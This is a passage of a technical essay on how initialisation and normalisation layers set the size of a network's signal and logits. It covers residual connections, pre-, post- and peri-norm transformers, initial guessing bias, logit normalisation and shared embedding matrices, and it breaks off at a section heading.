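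They tested the consequences on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with fully connected networks as wide as they were deep. They counted the passes through the data each network needed to reach 20 per cent test accuracy, where guessing gives about 10. Networks that preserved the signal's length started to learn quickly, and the others started late or not at all as depth increased. A properly initialised network of depth 100 reached the threshold sooner than one of depth 10, though it was also ten times wider. They used the same learning rate in every run and note that adjusting it for depth could compensate for a badly scaled start. The experiment therefore shows that the wrong scale delays training at an ordinary learning rate, but it does not test whether tuning the rate would remove the delay.

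### Variation between random draws

He's rule preserves the expected squared length, but a single network can be far from the expectation. For normal weights, a layer of width $m$ multiplies the mean squared activation by the average of $m$ independent copies of $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\xi)^2$, where $\xi$ is a standard normal variable. Each copy has mean 1 and variance 5, so the layer's factor has variance $5/m$. Over all the hidden layers, the relative variance of the squared length is about

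$$e^{5\beta} - 1, \qquad \beta = \sum_\ell \frac{1}{m_\ell}.$$

For eight layers of 2048 units, $\beta$ is 0.004, which gives the 7 per cent variation in length mentioned earlier. For a hundred layers of 100 units, $\beta$ is 1, and the squared length has a relative variance of about 147. Rare draws of the weights with very large activations raise the average, so the median network has only about 8 per cent of the expected squared length. In deep, narrow networks, the typical logit norm is therefore well below the value the recursion gives, even when the weights have exactly the right variance.

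Hanin and Rolnick prove in general that the variation grows exponentially in $\beta$. They treat it as a separate problem from a wrong mean, because initialisation alone cannot remove it, and they argue that it interferes with learning. The update to a layer's weights scales with the activations of the layer below. If those activations are tiny, the weights barely move from their random start, and if they are huge, a single update can effectively randomise the weights again. This explanation is a conjecture, but an experiment with narrow networks supports the role of $\beta$. Networks that alternated between layers of 30 and 10 units learned at about the same speed as networks with a constant width of 15, which have the same $\beta$. So did networks with all the wide layers first or all of them last. Networks with a constant width of 20 learned faster at every depth, although they had the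 same total number of units as the mixed networks.

### Residual connections

A residual network adds each block's output to its input:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \eta_\ell\,F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),$$

where $F_\ell$ is a small network, called the residual branch, and $\eta_\ell$ is its scale. Standard residual networks use $\eta = 1$. The squared length of the sum is

$$\|h_\ell\|^2 = \|h_{\ell-1}\|^2 + 2\eta_\ell\,h_{\ell-1}\!\cdot F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \eta_\ell^2\,\|F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})\|^2.$$

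If the branch ends in a random weight matrix, its output is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so the cross term averages zero. If the branch alone multiplies the expected squared length by $c$, the block multiplies it by $1 + \eta^2 c$.

This factor never falls below 1, so badly scaled weights do far less damage. With eight residual blocks of two square layers each, PyTorch's default weights and no normalisation, each branch has $c = 1/18$. The signal's length then grows by 24 per cent over the eight blocks, ignoring any ReLU after the additions. The same sixteen layers in a plain chain, each followed by a ReLU, would shrink it by a factor of about 1.7 million.

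In a residual network, the signal can grow too large. With $c = 1$ and $\eta = 1$, its squared length doubles at each block, so the 16 blocks of ResNet-34, a 34-layer image classifier, would make the signal 256 times as long. Setting $\eta = 1/\sqrt L$ for $L$ blocks limits the growth to a factor of 1.65 for any number of blocks. The batch normalisation inside ResNet branches also changes this calculation, because it resets the size of the branch's signal at every block.

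Hanin and Rolnick reach a stricter condition on the scales $\eta_\ell$ because the branches in their analysis end in a ReLU. The output of such a branch is never negative, so it tends to point the same way as the accumulated signal, and the cross term in the squared norm no longer vanishes. Growth is then exponential in the sum of the scales, rather than in the sum of their squares as it is when the branch ends in a weight matrix. The mean squared activation therefore stays bounded as blocks are added only if the scales have a finite sum. A scale of $\eta = 1/L$ meets this condition. A scale of $\eta = 1/\sqrt L$ is small enough when the branch ends in a weight matrix, but it is too large here because the sum is $\sqrt L$.

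They checked the result on networks whose branches were single layers of five units. With $\eta = 1$ the activations grew exponentially with depth. With scales that decayed geometrically, as $0.9^\ell$, $0.75^\ell$ or $0.5^\ell$, the growth levelled off, and the final size of the activations was a good predictor of how soon training began to make progress. They also prove that if the scales keep the mean bounded, the variation between layers stays bounded too, unless it arises inside the individual branches. Residual networks can therefore be deep and fairly narrow without the large random variation of a plain network of the same shape.

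### VGG-19 and ResNets before training

VGG-19 is an image classifier from 2014 with 16 convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and no residual connections. Masarczyk and colleagues measured the logit norms of randomly initialised networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and found that VGG-19's were orders of magnitude smaller than those of the ResNets.

The gap is in the direction the recursion predicts, but the paper does not establish what causes it. The paper gives no initialisation scheme for either family and describes batch normalisation only for the ResNets. Several versions of VGG-19 are in common use, and the recursion gives a rough estimate of the gap for each.

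Normalisation layers keep the mean square $q$ of a ResNet's last hidden units at order 1. A readout with PyTorch's default weights then gives a logit scale of $s = \sqrt{q/3}$, or about a half.

*Deep Gradient Boosting* (2019) describes the original VGG-19 as having no batch normalisation and two hidden linear layers of 4096 units before the output. According to *AutoInit* (2022), PyTorch's implementation uses the fan-out form of He initialisation, $\sigma^2 = 2/\text{fan-out}$, which preserves the size of the gradients instead of the activations. Each convolution multiplies the mean squared activation by its input channels divided by its output channels. Across all the convolutions, the intermediate channel counts cancel, leaving $3/512$, because a colour image has three channels and the last convolution has 512. The root-mean-square activation is therefore 13 times smaller after the convolutions.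 The same implementation draws the fully connected weights with $\sigma = 0.01$, and the two matrices with 4096 inputs together shrink the signal by another factor of about five. For standardised images, $s$ is then near 0.025, about 20 times smaller than for the ResNet.

Max pooling has the opposite effect. VGG-19 has five pooling layers, each of which keeps the largest value in every block of four positions. The square of that value cannot exceed the sum of the four squares, so each pooling layer raises the mean square at most fourfold, and all five raise $s$ at most 32-fold. The actual increase should be smaller, because neighbouring positions hold similar values, but it could still close much of a 20-fold gap. *Data-dependent Initializations of Convolutional Neural Networks* objects more generally that the standard derivations leave out pooling and dropout, and recommends setting the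 scale from real training data.

The shortfall is much larger in a version without batch normalisation in which every layer keeps PyTorch's default weights. Eighteen of its weight matrices follow a ReLU, and together they shrink the image's contribution by a factor of about ten million. Pooling can restore at most a factor of 32, so the biases set the size of the logits. With 4096 inputs to the readout, $s$ is about 0.01, which is about 50 times smaller than in the ResNet and nearly identical for every image.

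Batch normalisation would remove most of the effect. *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm* (2020) uses VGG networks that Liu and colleagues adapted for CIFAR-10, with batch normalisation after every convolution. In such a network the scale of the convolutional weights does not affect the size of the logits, and only the layers after the last normalisation can shrink the signal. Two hidden linear layers with PyTorch's default initialisation would reduce it about sixfold. A gap of several orders of magnitude therefore fits a VGG-19 without batch normalisation better than one with it. It also fits the default initialisation better than PyTorch's own VGG scheme.

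Random variation between draws is too small to explain the gap. The convolutional layers of VGG-19 have between 64 and 512 channels, and the reciprocals of the channel counts sum to about 0.08, which implies that the length of the signal varies by roughly 30 per cent between draws.

VGG's lack of residual connections matters mainly without normalisation, when the factor by which each layer scales its input carries through to the output. There is some evidence that this is not the only relevant difference between VGG and ResNet. In *Data representations in non-stationary optimization*, Masarczyk (2025) trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with their residual connections removed, and their hidden layers still had a higher numerical rank than those of VGG networks. Masarczyk leaves the reason open. The ranks were measured in trained networks, so they are only indirect evidence about the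 logits at initialisation.

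## Where normalisation layers sit, and what each position does to the logits

A normalisation layer measures the typical size of a set of activations and divides by it, so a badly chosen $\sigma$ in an earlier layer no longer changes the size of what follows. Operations between the last normalisation layer and the softmax can change that size again, so the effect on the logits depends on where the layer sits. The position also affects how much the logits vary between inputs, which the logit norm does not measure.

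### The three formulas

Let $g_{in}$ be the value of unit $i$ for example $n$ in a layer of $m$ units. Batch normalisation computes

$$\mathrm{BN}(g)_{in} = a_i\,\frac{g_{in}-\mu_i}{\delta_i}+b_i,$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\delta_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of unit $i$ over the examples in the mini-batch. Layer normalisation has the same form but takes its statistics over the $m$ units of a single example:

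$$\mathrm{LN}(g)_{in} = a_i\,\frac{g_{in}-\mu_n}{\delta_n}+b_i.$$

RMS normalisation leaves out the mean and divides by the root mean square:

$$\mathrm{RMS}(g)_{in} = a_i\,\frac{g_{in}}{r_n}, \qquad r_n = \sqrt{\tfrac1m\textstyle\sum_i g_{in}^2}.$$

Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The gains $a_i$ start at 1 and the shifts $b_i$ at 0, and training adjusts both.

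Layer and RMS normalisation give every example's vector a mean square of exactly 1 before the gain is applied, so its length is $\sqrt m$, or 45.3 at width $m = 2048$. Batch normalisation fixes each unit's mean square over the batch, so the squared length averages $m$, but individual examples can be longer or shorter. With all gains equal to $a$, the length becomes $a\sqrt m$. Training can therefore restore any overall scale that the layer removed, but only through the gains, which are the same for every example.

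### Two meanings of "pre-norm"

In a plain network, "pre-norm" can mean that the normalisation layer comes before the activation function. In a transformer, it nearly always means that the layer normalises the input of a residual branch, while "post-norm" means that it normalises the sum after the branch is added back. Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Place the Norm Matters*, use the terms for the position relative to the activation. Their introduction, however, treats the two meanings as the same, with the original transformer as an example of post-norm and the LLaMA language models as examples of pre-norm.

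In the feed-forward part of a pre-norm transformer block, the order is normalisation, weights, activation, weights, addition. A weight matrix separates the normalisation from the activation, so a theorem about a norm directly before ReLU does not apply to this block. Here "pre-norm" and "post-norm" refer only to residual blocks.

### Before or after the activation

With the norm before the activation, the weighted sums have a mean square of 1 and ReLU halves it, so a hidden vector of width $m$ has length $\sqrt{m/2}$. With the norm after the activation, the length is $\sqrt m$. The logit standard deviation $s$ is this length times $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the readout weights.

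| Norm in the last hidden layer | Length of hidden vector | $s$, PyTorch default readout | $s$, He readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ReLU | 32.0 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| After ReLU | 45.3 | 0.58 | 1.41 |

The eight-layer classifier with PyTorch's default weights and no biases had an $s$ of 0.00045, so adding a single normalisation layer in its last hidden layer raises the logits about a thousandfold. Moving that normalisation layer from one side of the ReLU to the other changes the logits by only a factor of $\sqrt2$.

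A positive gain $a$ scales the logits by the same factor whether it is applied before or after ReLU, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(ag) = a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(g)$. The effect of a shift depends on its position. A positive shift before ReLU makes more units active. A shift after ReLU adds a fixed vector to every example's hidden state, so the readout also adds a fixed vector to every example's logits.

### Initial guessing bias

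The position of normalisation relative to ReLU has a larger effect on whether an untrained network favours one class. Francazi and colleagues call this initial guessing bias. Their theory covers infinitely wide, fully connected ReLU networks with He weights and no biases, for two classes and inputs with independent standard normal entries. It describes the fraction $G_0$ of the dataset that a freshly initialised network assigns to class 0. By symmetry, $G_0$ averages one half over random draws of the weights, but it can be far from one half for a single network.

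For one fixed draw of the weights, the logit $z_c$ varies over the inputs around a centre $\mu_c$. That centre depends on the weights, and over many draws it varies around zero. The variance ratio compares the two kinds of variation:

$$R = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{weights}}(\mu_c)}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{inputs}}(z_c)}.$$

Francazi and colleagues write $R$ as $\gamma$. If $R$ is near zero, the two logits overlap and the network assigns about half the inputs to each class. If $R$ is large, the logits' centres lie far apart compared with the spread around them, and the network assigns almost every input to the same class. In this setting, the fraction of inputs assigned to a given class is $G_0 = \Phi(\sqrt R\,\xi)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and $\xi$ is a standard normal number drawn once per network. The favoured class receives $\tfrac12 + \arctan(\sqrt R)/\pi$ of the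 inputs on average.

The bias arises because ReLU's outputs are non-negative, which gives all hidden vectors a common direction. A random readout maps that direction to a fixed offset for each class. Softmax does not cancel these offsets because they differ between classes.

For a single hidden layer, $R$ is the squared mean of a ReLU output divided by its variance, which is $1/(\pi-1)$, or 0.47. Each further layer makes different inputs look more alike. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the weighted sums for two inputs, a wide ReLU layer turns it into

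$$\rho' = \frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \rho\,(\pi - \arccos\rho)}{\pi},$$

and $R = \rho/(1-\rho)$. Starting from unrelated inputs, $\rho$ reaches 0.83 after eight layers.

Francazi and colleagues prove four results about how normalisation changes this bias. Layer normalisation before ReLU multiplies both variances by the same factor, so $R$ is the same as without normalisation and the bias keeps growing with depth. Batch normalisation before ReLU recentres every unit over the data in each layer, and ReLU then creates the offset again, so $R$ stays at its one-layer value. After ReLU, either kind of normalisation subtracts the mean that causes the offset, and $R$ falls to zero.

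| Normalisation | $R$, one hidden layer | $R$, eight hidden layers | Average share of the favoured class, eight layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 5.0 | 87% |
| Layer norm before ReLU | 0.47 | 5.0 | 87% |
| Batch norm before ReLU | 0.47 | 0.47 | 69% |
| Batch or layer norm after ReLU | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Two networks can have the same logit norm even though their logits vary by different amounts from input to input. The eight-layer classifier with He weights and no normalisation has a root-mean-square logit of $s = 1.41$ and a Frobenius norm of about 1,000 over the CIFAR-10 training set. Adding layer normalisation after every ReLU, with a He readout, leaves both values unchanged. For unrelated inputs, however, 83 per cent of the mean squared logit in the network without normalisation is an offset that every input shares. The part that varies from input to input has a root-mean-square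 size of only about 0.58, compared with 1.41 in the normalised network.

Francazi and colleagues extend their layer-norm results to RMS normalisation, arguing that the average over a layer's units is zero at initialisation. This average is zero for weighted sums, so the two norms are equivalent when placed before ReLU. They differ after ReLU, because the outputs have a positive mean that RMS normalisation does not subtract. At large width, an RMS norm placed there divides all hidden vectors by nearly the same number, which leaves $R$ unchanged.

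Layer normalisation after ReLU also depends on all units having the same average over the data, because it subtracts an average over units. On MNIST, where the inputs are strongly correlated because the corner pixels are always blank, it reduced the bias without removing it. Batch normalisation after ReLU, which subtracts each unit's own average, still gave nearly balanced predictions. On CIFAR-10, the distribution of $G_0$ was close to the theory for random inputs.

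### What the bias does to training

Francazi and colleagues first trained networks with one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units on two overlapping clouds of random points, and sorted the random initialisations by $G_0$. Balanced and biased starts took different times to converge, but their per-class results differed more. From a balanced start the accuracies on the two classes rose together, while from a biased start the initially favoured class stayed ahead well into training, even though the dataset had equal numbers of both. After a biased start, overall accuracy early in training therefore mostly reflects one class, which matters when picking hyperparameters from short runs.

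Adding batch or layer normalisation before ReLU did not change this pattern. With normalisation after ReLU, every initialisation was balanced. The same difference appeared in classifying CIFAR-10 images as vehicles or animals.

The advantage is smaller elsewhere. In networks with 20 hidden layers, the per-class differences persisted, but the position of the norm made little difference to how fast overall accuracy rose. An MLP-Mixer, an image model made of fully connected layers, learned to tell cats from dogs about equally well with layer normalisation on either side of the activation. A gap appeared only when the experimenters added a constant to every pixel, which raises the bias, and it widened as the constant grew. The clearest practical support comes from ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, which converged faster with batch normalisation after the activation than before it. The share of predictions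 going to its most-predicted class also fell sooner, and test accuracy still differed after the training curves had met.

Francazi and colleagues' theory implies that moving the norm after the activation decreases the typical share of the most-predicted class. But for untrained ResNet-101 and Swin-L, a large vision transformer, on the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, they report an increase, which they describe as agreeing with the theory. Either the labels in that comparison are reversed or the theory does not apply to these architectures, and it is unclear from the paper which. The theory is well supported for fully connected networks, but this result leaves it unproven for large modern ones.

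### Inside a residual block

In a transformer, each token has a vector that passes from block to block, often called the residual stream. A sublayer $F$, either attention or a feed-forward network, reads the vector $x$ and adds to it. The main placements are these:

| Placement | Update | Size of the stream | What stays free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | $x \leftarrow \mathrm{Norm}(x + F(x))$ | reset after every sublayer | the gains |
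| Pre-norm | $x \leftarrow x + F(\mathrm{Norm}(x))$ | accumulates | the size of each addition |
| Peri-norm | $x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{Norm}(F(\mathrm{Norm}(x)))$ | accumulates in fixed steps | the gains on the additions |

Suppose a pre-norm transformer has 24 layers, and so 48 sublayers, each adding an independent vector with the same variance as the initial vector. The final vector then has 49 times the initial variance and is 7 times as long. Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues (2026) note in *KiteNorm* that GPT-2 multiplies the initial output weights of every sublayer by $1/\sqrt{48}$ at this depth, which reduces the growth in length to a factor of 1.41.

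Training soon makes these calculations inaccurate. In *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter model over its first 6.3 billion training tokens. The variance of the pre-norm stream grows linearly with depth at initialisation, but it became exponential in depth during training. The post-norm variance stayed roughly constant. With peri-norm, each sublayer adds a vector of nearly fixed variance, so growth is close to linear. The learned gain on the output norm sets the size of that vector, and training can raise it. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) lists OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 among the open language models that use peri-norm.

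Pre-norm blocks tolerate the growth because each one normalises its own input, so doubling the length of the stream does not change what the next sublayer receives. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes the magnitude as nearly harmless in the forward pass. However, a later sublayer has to produce a larger output to change the direction of a longer vector by the same amount. In *SiameseNorm*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) saw near-exponential growth in a 1.3-billion-parameter pre-norm model and tried to flatten it by normalising the embeddings, which raised the initial length from about 2 to about 45. The early layers became more even, but perplexity, the exponential of the loss per token, got worse by 0.4.

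Post-norm avoids dilution and pays in the backward pass. Every gradient has to go through every norm, including the part that would otherwise travel unchanged along the skip connection. Trochelmann and colleagues prove that the derivative of layer normalisation has a spectral norm of at most

$$\frac{\max_i |a_i|}{\delta},$$

the largest gain divided by the standard deviation of the vector entering the norm. If a unit-variance stream meets an independent sublayer output of unit variance, $\delta = \sqrt2$ and the norm shrinks the skip-path gradient by at least $\sqrt2$. Over 48 sublayers this comes to a factor of about 17 million, although paths through the sublayers add some of the gradient back. The bound also shows what the gain does here: raising it lets more gradient through while making the stream larger.

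$\delta$ also changes during training. A normalisation layer's output does not depend on the length of its input, so the loss gradient is perpendicular to the input vector, and a step perpendicular to a vector makes it longer. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) proves that, in a post-norm block whose token vectors have all become identical, one gradient step on the sublayer's output weights strictly lengthens the vector entering the norm. In a 12-layer post-norm model at a high learning rate, Trochelmann and colleagues observed the variance expanding as the token vectors aligned, and shrinking the sublayer outputs reversed both. According to *Transforming Rank* (2026), normalising a branch's input or output avoids this loss of rank with depth, but normalising after the addition does not.

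Several designs combine these placements. *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs* (2026) describes HybridNorm as normalising the queries, keys and values inside attention and using post-norm for the feed-forward part. SiameseNorm keeps two streams, one with a norm after each addition and one without, and feeds both to the same sublayers. KiteNorm uses post-norm but scales down the sublayer outputs, adds a norm to each sublayer's input, uses scalar gains, and applies a penalty when the variance entering the outer norm exceeds 1.

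| Study and measure (lower is better) | Post-norm | Pre-norm | Peri-norm | Newer design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 1.5B parameters, loss | 5.38 | 3.29 | 3.18 | |
| Li and colleagues, 1.3B parameters, perplexity at learning rate 0.001 | diverged | 10.84 | 10.84 | 10.43 (SiameseNorm) |
| Trochelmann and colleagues, perplexity at each method's best learning rate | 24.8 | 20.2 | 21.4 | 19.1 (KiteNorm) |

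Plain post-norm comes last in all three studies. Peri-norm beats pre-norm in one, ties with it in another and loses to it in the third, where the pre-norm baseline included GPT-2's scaling. Both newer designs won in their inventors' own comparisons, so independent replication would be stronger evidence than the size of their margins. The hybrids differ more in their stability at high learning rates than in their best scores. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, HybridNorm beat pre-norm at a learning rate of 0.0004, with a perplexity of 10.91 against 11.21, but diverged at 0.001.

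In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), post-norm was harder to tune than pre-norm even with a larger hyperparameter search, which covered 511 post-norm configurations at 4 million parameters and 512 at 34 million, against 128 pre-norm configurations at each size. Pre-norm can be the riskier choice at greater depth, however. In *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026), which studies looped transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, the pre-norm version diverged at larger depths, while extra loops did not make the post-norm version more expressive.

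### Just before the readout

Growth in the stream would reach the logits if the readout acted on it directly. In practice pre-norm transformers end with one more norm, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes, and a post-norm stack already ends with one. In both cases the readout receives a vector of length $\sqrt m$, so

$$s = \sigma_{\text{out}}\sqrt m$$

before training. The sevenfold growth in the 48-sublayer example makes no difference to the initial logit norm. Neither do the initial scales of any earlier layers, except through the direction of the final vector. SiameseNorm is an exception in detail, because its readout receives the sum of two normalised streams, which can be up to $2\sqrt m$ long.

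An RMS norm before the readout changes the length of the last hidden vector but not its direction, so problems from earlier layers can still affect the logits. In the eight-layer classifier with PyTorch's default biases, the biases contribute far more to that vector than the image does. The norm scales the whole vector up, and $s$ rises to about 0.58, but at most about 0.05 of that depends on the image. The rest is the same for all 50,000 images. The logit norm then looks normal even though the logits barely differ between images. Normalising in every hidden layer avoids the problem because it keeps the signal from becoming so small that the biases dominate it.

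Pre-norm transformers often develop a few very large activations, which could have a similar effect. If one entry of a 768-entry vector is 100 and the others have size 1, the root mean square is 3.74, so the norm turns the large entry into 26.7 and the others into entries of size 0.27. About 93 per cent of the squared length is in one unit. If that unit were large for every token, the logits for each token would be mostly a multiple of the same readout column.

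The initial scale of the earlier layers no longer affects the logits, but it still affects how fast those layers' weights change direction during training. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying one hidden weight matrix by a positive number $c$ leaves the normalised vector and the loss unchanged, so by the chain rule it divides the gradient with respect to that matrix by $c$. PyTorch's default weights are $\sqrt6$ times smaller than He's, so their gradients are $\sqrt6$ times larger, and a step of plain gradient descent is six times larger relative to the weights.

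With a final norm, the network also cannot reduce the loss by lengthening the last hidden vector $h$. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) compares the gradient $\nabla_h L$ with and without the norm. With it, $\mathrm{Norm}(ch) = \mathrm{Norm}(h)$ for every positive $c$, and differentiating with respect to $c$ gives $\nabla_h L\cdot h = 0$. Without it, cross-entropy's usual push towards larger logits acts directly on $h$, and a small gradient step lengthens $h$ on every example the network already gets right.

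One set of experiments gradually replaced each RMS norm with a fixed learned scaling while training transformers of 1 to 30 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories. Removing the final norm as well made the logits grow rapidly. A penalty that pulled the length of the last hidden vector back to a fixed target suppressed most of this growth, and the resulting norm-free models ended with a validation loss 0.8 to 1.8 per cent above that of the ordinary ones. The experiments used no weight decay, which would have opposed some of the growth.

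Logits can still grow with a final norm. Under RMS normalisation their length is at most $\|W\|_2\,\max_i|a_i|\,\sqrt m$, and training can raise both the gains $a_i$ and the readout $W$. Raising them is an easy way to lower the loss on an example the network already classifies correctly. The norm prevents the network from lengthening the hidden vectors of easy examples one by one, so any growth has to go through parameters that all examples share.

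### On the logits, or on the readout as well

Normalising after the readout stops the logit norm from growing, at least while the gain is fixed, and Masarczyk and colleagues argue that it counters rank-deficit bias for this reason. Their supporting experiment added layer normalisation to a fully connected network and measured its final rank, but the description omits where the layers were placed. The effect on the norm follows from the formula in any case, because layer normalisation over $C$ logits gives them a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and therefore a norm of $\sqrt C$, whatever the network before it does.

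Fixing the size also limits the confidence. For logits of length $\ell$, the largest possible lead of one class over all the others comes from setting the others equal, with all the logits summing to zero. The lead is then

$$\ell\,\sqrt{\frac{C}{C-1}}.$$

Layer normalisation without a gain gives ten logits a norm of $\ell = \sqrt{10}$, so the top logit can exceed nine equal others by at most 3.33. The top probability therefore cannot exceed 76 per cent, and the loss cannot fall below 0.28. With 100 classes the limit on the top probability is 99.6 per cent. With two classes, layer normalisation turns any pair of unequal logits into $+1$ and $-1$, so every prediction has a confidence of 88 per cent. A learned gain of 2 raises the ten-class limit from 76 to 99 per cent.

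LogitNorm divides the logits by their length and by $\tau$ without subtracting the mean, so the resulting logits have length $1/\tau$. A uniform prediction remains possible because the logits can all be equal. The choice of $\tau$ limits the probability the model can give any class. With ten classes, the limit is about 24 per cent at $\tau = 1$ and above 99.9 per cent at $\tau = 0.1$. The initial norm of the raw logits no longer affects the starting probabilities, but it still affects the gradient. Differentiating $z/(\tau\|z\|)$ leaves a factor of $1/\|z\|$, so very small raw logits produce very large gradients.

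A cosine classifier normalises the hidden vector and each row of the readout, and multiplies their cosine by a scale $\alpha$:

$$z_k = \alpha\,\frac{r_k\cdot h}{\|r_k\|\,\|h\|}.$$

When the rows and the hidden vector are both normalised, every logit lies between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. If only one is normalised, the other can still grow in length.

Two random directions in $m$ dimensions have a cosine of typical size $1/\sqrt m$, so an untrained cosine classifier has $s = \alpha/\sqrt m$. At width 2048 and $\alpha = 1$ this is 0.022, and the predictions are almost uniform. Unlike the raw readout's $\sigma$, though, $\alpha$ also caps the trained model. If the hidden vectors reach the best arrangement, in which each one matches its own class row and the rows spread out as evenly as possible, a probability $p$ for the correct class requires

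$$\alpha \ge \frac{C-1}{C}\,\ln\frac{(C-1)\,p}{1-p}.$$

For $p = 0.99$, the minimum $\alpha$ is 6.1 with ten classes, 9.1 with a hundred and 11.5 with a thousand. An $\alpha$ of 10 is therefore enough for ten classes, but at width 2048 it gives an initial $s$ of only 0.22. Starting at $s = 1$ would need an $\alpha$ of 45.

Many implementations learn $\alpha$, which lets training increase the scale of the logits again. A larger $\alpha$ lowers the loss on every example where the correct class leads, so training keeps raising it on a dataset that the model classifies well. When all examples share a single learned scale, the model can be less confident about a hard example only by placing its hidden vector between the class rows. Normalised transformers, which hold hidden vectors and weight rows at unit length throughout, also need a learned scale because their logits would otherwise lie between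 $-1$ and $1$. The starting value of that scale has to take the width into account.

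## The output layer: initial scale, shared embeddings, multipliers and caps

When a normalisation layer feeds a random readout whose weights have standard deviation $\sigma$, the logits start with a standard deviation of $s = \sigma\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the width. The readout's initial scale, the width and any multiplier on the logits therefore set the starting norm, whatever the earlier layers do.

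Since GPT-2, many language models have used $\sigma = 0.02$ at every width. For a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, where uniform guessing costs 10.82 nats, the formula $\ln C + s^2/2$ gives these starting losses:

| Readout | Width $m$ | $s$ | First-step loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma = 0.02$ | 768 | 0.55 | 10.98 |
| $\sigma = 0.02$ | 4096 | 1.28 | 11.64 |
| $\sigma = 1$, shared with the input embedding | 768 | 27.7 | formula fails |

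The simulations by Schaeffer and Koyejo went up to $s^2 = 2$, which covers the first two rows. Both models start with a loss close to that of uniform guessing, and the wider one starts 0.82 nats above it.

The formula would give an excess of 384 nats for the third row, but it does not apply there because $s$ is far above the threshold of 4.65 for this vocabulary. The largest of 50,257 normal draws averages about 4.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the largest logit is near 117. If the readout were independent of the hidden vector, the loss would also be about 117 nats.

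### A shared matrix favours the current token

A language model looks up each input token in an embedding matrix with one row per token. The readout also has one row per token, so many models use the same matrix for both. Sharing the matrix saves 39 million weights in the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million.

Sharing breaks the independence that the estimate of 117 relies on. The residual stream starts from the embedding $e_x$ of the current token $x$, and the final vector still points partly in that direction. If $\rho$ is the cosine between $h$ and $e_x$, the logit for predicting the same token again is

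$$z_x = \|h\|\,\|e_x\|\,\rho \approx \sqrt m\cdot\sigma\sqrt m\cdot\rho = \rho\,\sigma m.$$

That is $\rho\sqrt m$ times the standard deviation of the other logits. With $\sigma = 1$, $m = 768$ and a cosine of only 0.3, the current token's logit is 230. The untrained model therefore assigns nearly all its probability to repeating the token, and its loss is about 230 nats whenever the next token is different. With $\sigma = 0.02$ the logit is $15.4\rho$, which dominates the softmax only if the cosine exceeds about 0.7.

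### Why the input and the output want different scales

A small $\sigma$ works well for the logits but gives the residual stream a very small norm at its start. The backward pass through a normalisation layer divides gradients by the typical size of the layer's input entries, as *Initialization of Large Language Models via Reparameterization to Mitigate Loss Spikes* (2024) derives for RMS normalisation. When the stream's entries have size 0.02, the first normalisation layers therefore multiply the gradients passing back through them by 50.

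*Spike No More* (2023) connects this to loss spikes, the sudden jumps in loss that can ruin a long training run. It recommends a large shortcut, meaning a stream that starts with large enough entries, and small initial weights in the sublayers. Models with Glorot's initialisation met neither condition and spiked most often. Models with scaled-up embeddings met the first and spiked less often, and models that met both avoided spikes.

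A large input embedding can also help for reasons unrelated to stability. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) studies models with extra embeddings for short sequences of tokens. The attention output dominated these embeddings in the residual stream, and the imbalance grew during training even though the initial norms matched the baseline's. Multiplying the embeddings by the square root of the width, or normalising them, improved performance substantially but had no significant effect on stability.

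Entries of size about 1 therefore work better on the input side, while $s = 1$ on the output side needs $\sigma = 1/\sqrt m$, which is 0.036 at width 768. A shared matrix cannot have both scales, so a multiplier has to correct for the difference. The table shows the main options at this width.

| Shared matrix | Input multiplier | Logit multiplier | Size of input entries | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
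| $\sigma = 0.02$ | none | none | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| $\sigma = 0.02$ | $1/\sigma = 50$ | none | 1 | 0.55 |
| $\sigma = 1$ | none | none | 1 | 27.7 |
| $\sigma = 1/\sqrt m$ | $\sqrt m = 27.7$ | none | 1 | 1 |
| $\sigma = 1$ | none | $1/\sqrt m = 0.036$ | 1 | 1 |

With an input multiplier of $\sqrt m$, the input entries have size $\sigma\sqrt m$, the same as the logit standard deviation, so one choice of $\sigma$ sets both. The original 2017 transformer already used this multiplier. *The Devil is in the Detail* (2021) reports that most implementations combined it with Glorot's initialisation, which sets $\sigma$ from the average of the width and the vocabulary size. For 768 units and 50,257 tokens, that gives $\sigma = 0.0063$, so the input entries and the logits both start at only about 0.17. The paper also proposes leaving the token embeddings small and shrinking the position embeddings to match.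 This restores the balance between the two kinds of embedding, but the residual stream still has a small norm.

The other remedy is to multiply the logits. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) computes them as

$$z = \frac{\alpha}{\tilde m}\,Wh,$$

where $\tilde m$ is the width relative to a base model and $\alpha$ is a number to tune. This form allows sharing, because the paper's rules for initialising the input and output matrices are compatible. The last two rows of the table describe identical untrained networks, but an optimiser step of the same absolute size is a 28 times larger relative change to the smaller weights.

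Neither remedy removes the preference for the current token. Its logit is $27.7\rho$ in both rows, so once $\rho$ is above about 0.4, the token outweighs the rest of the vocabulary combined in the softmax.

### What recent models do

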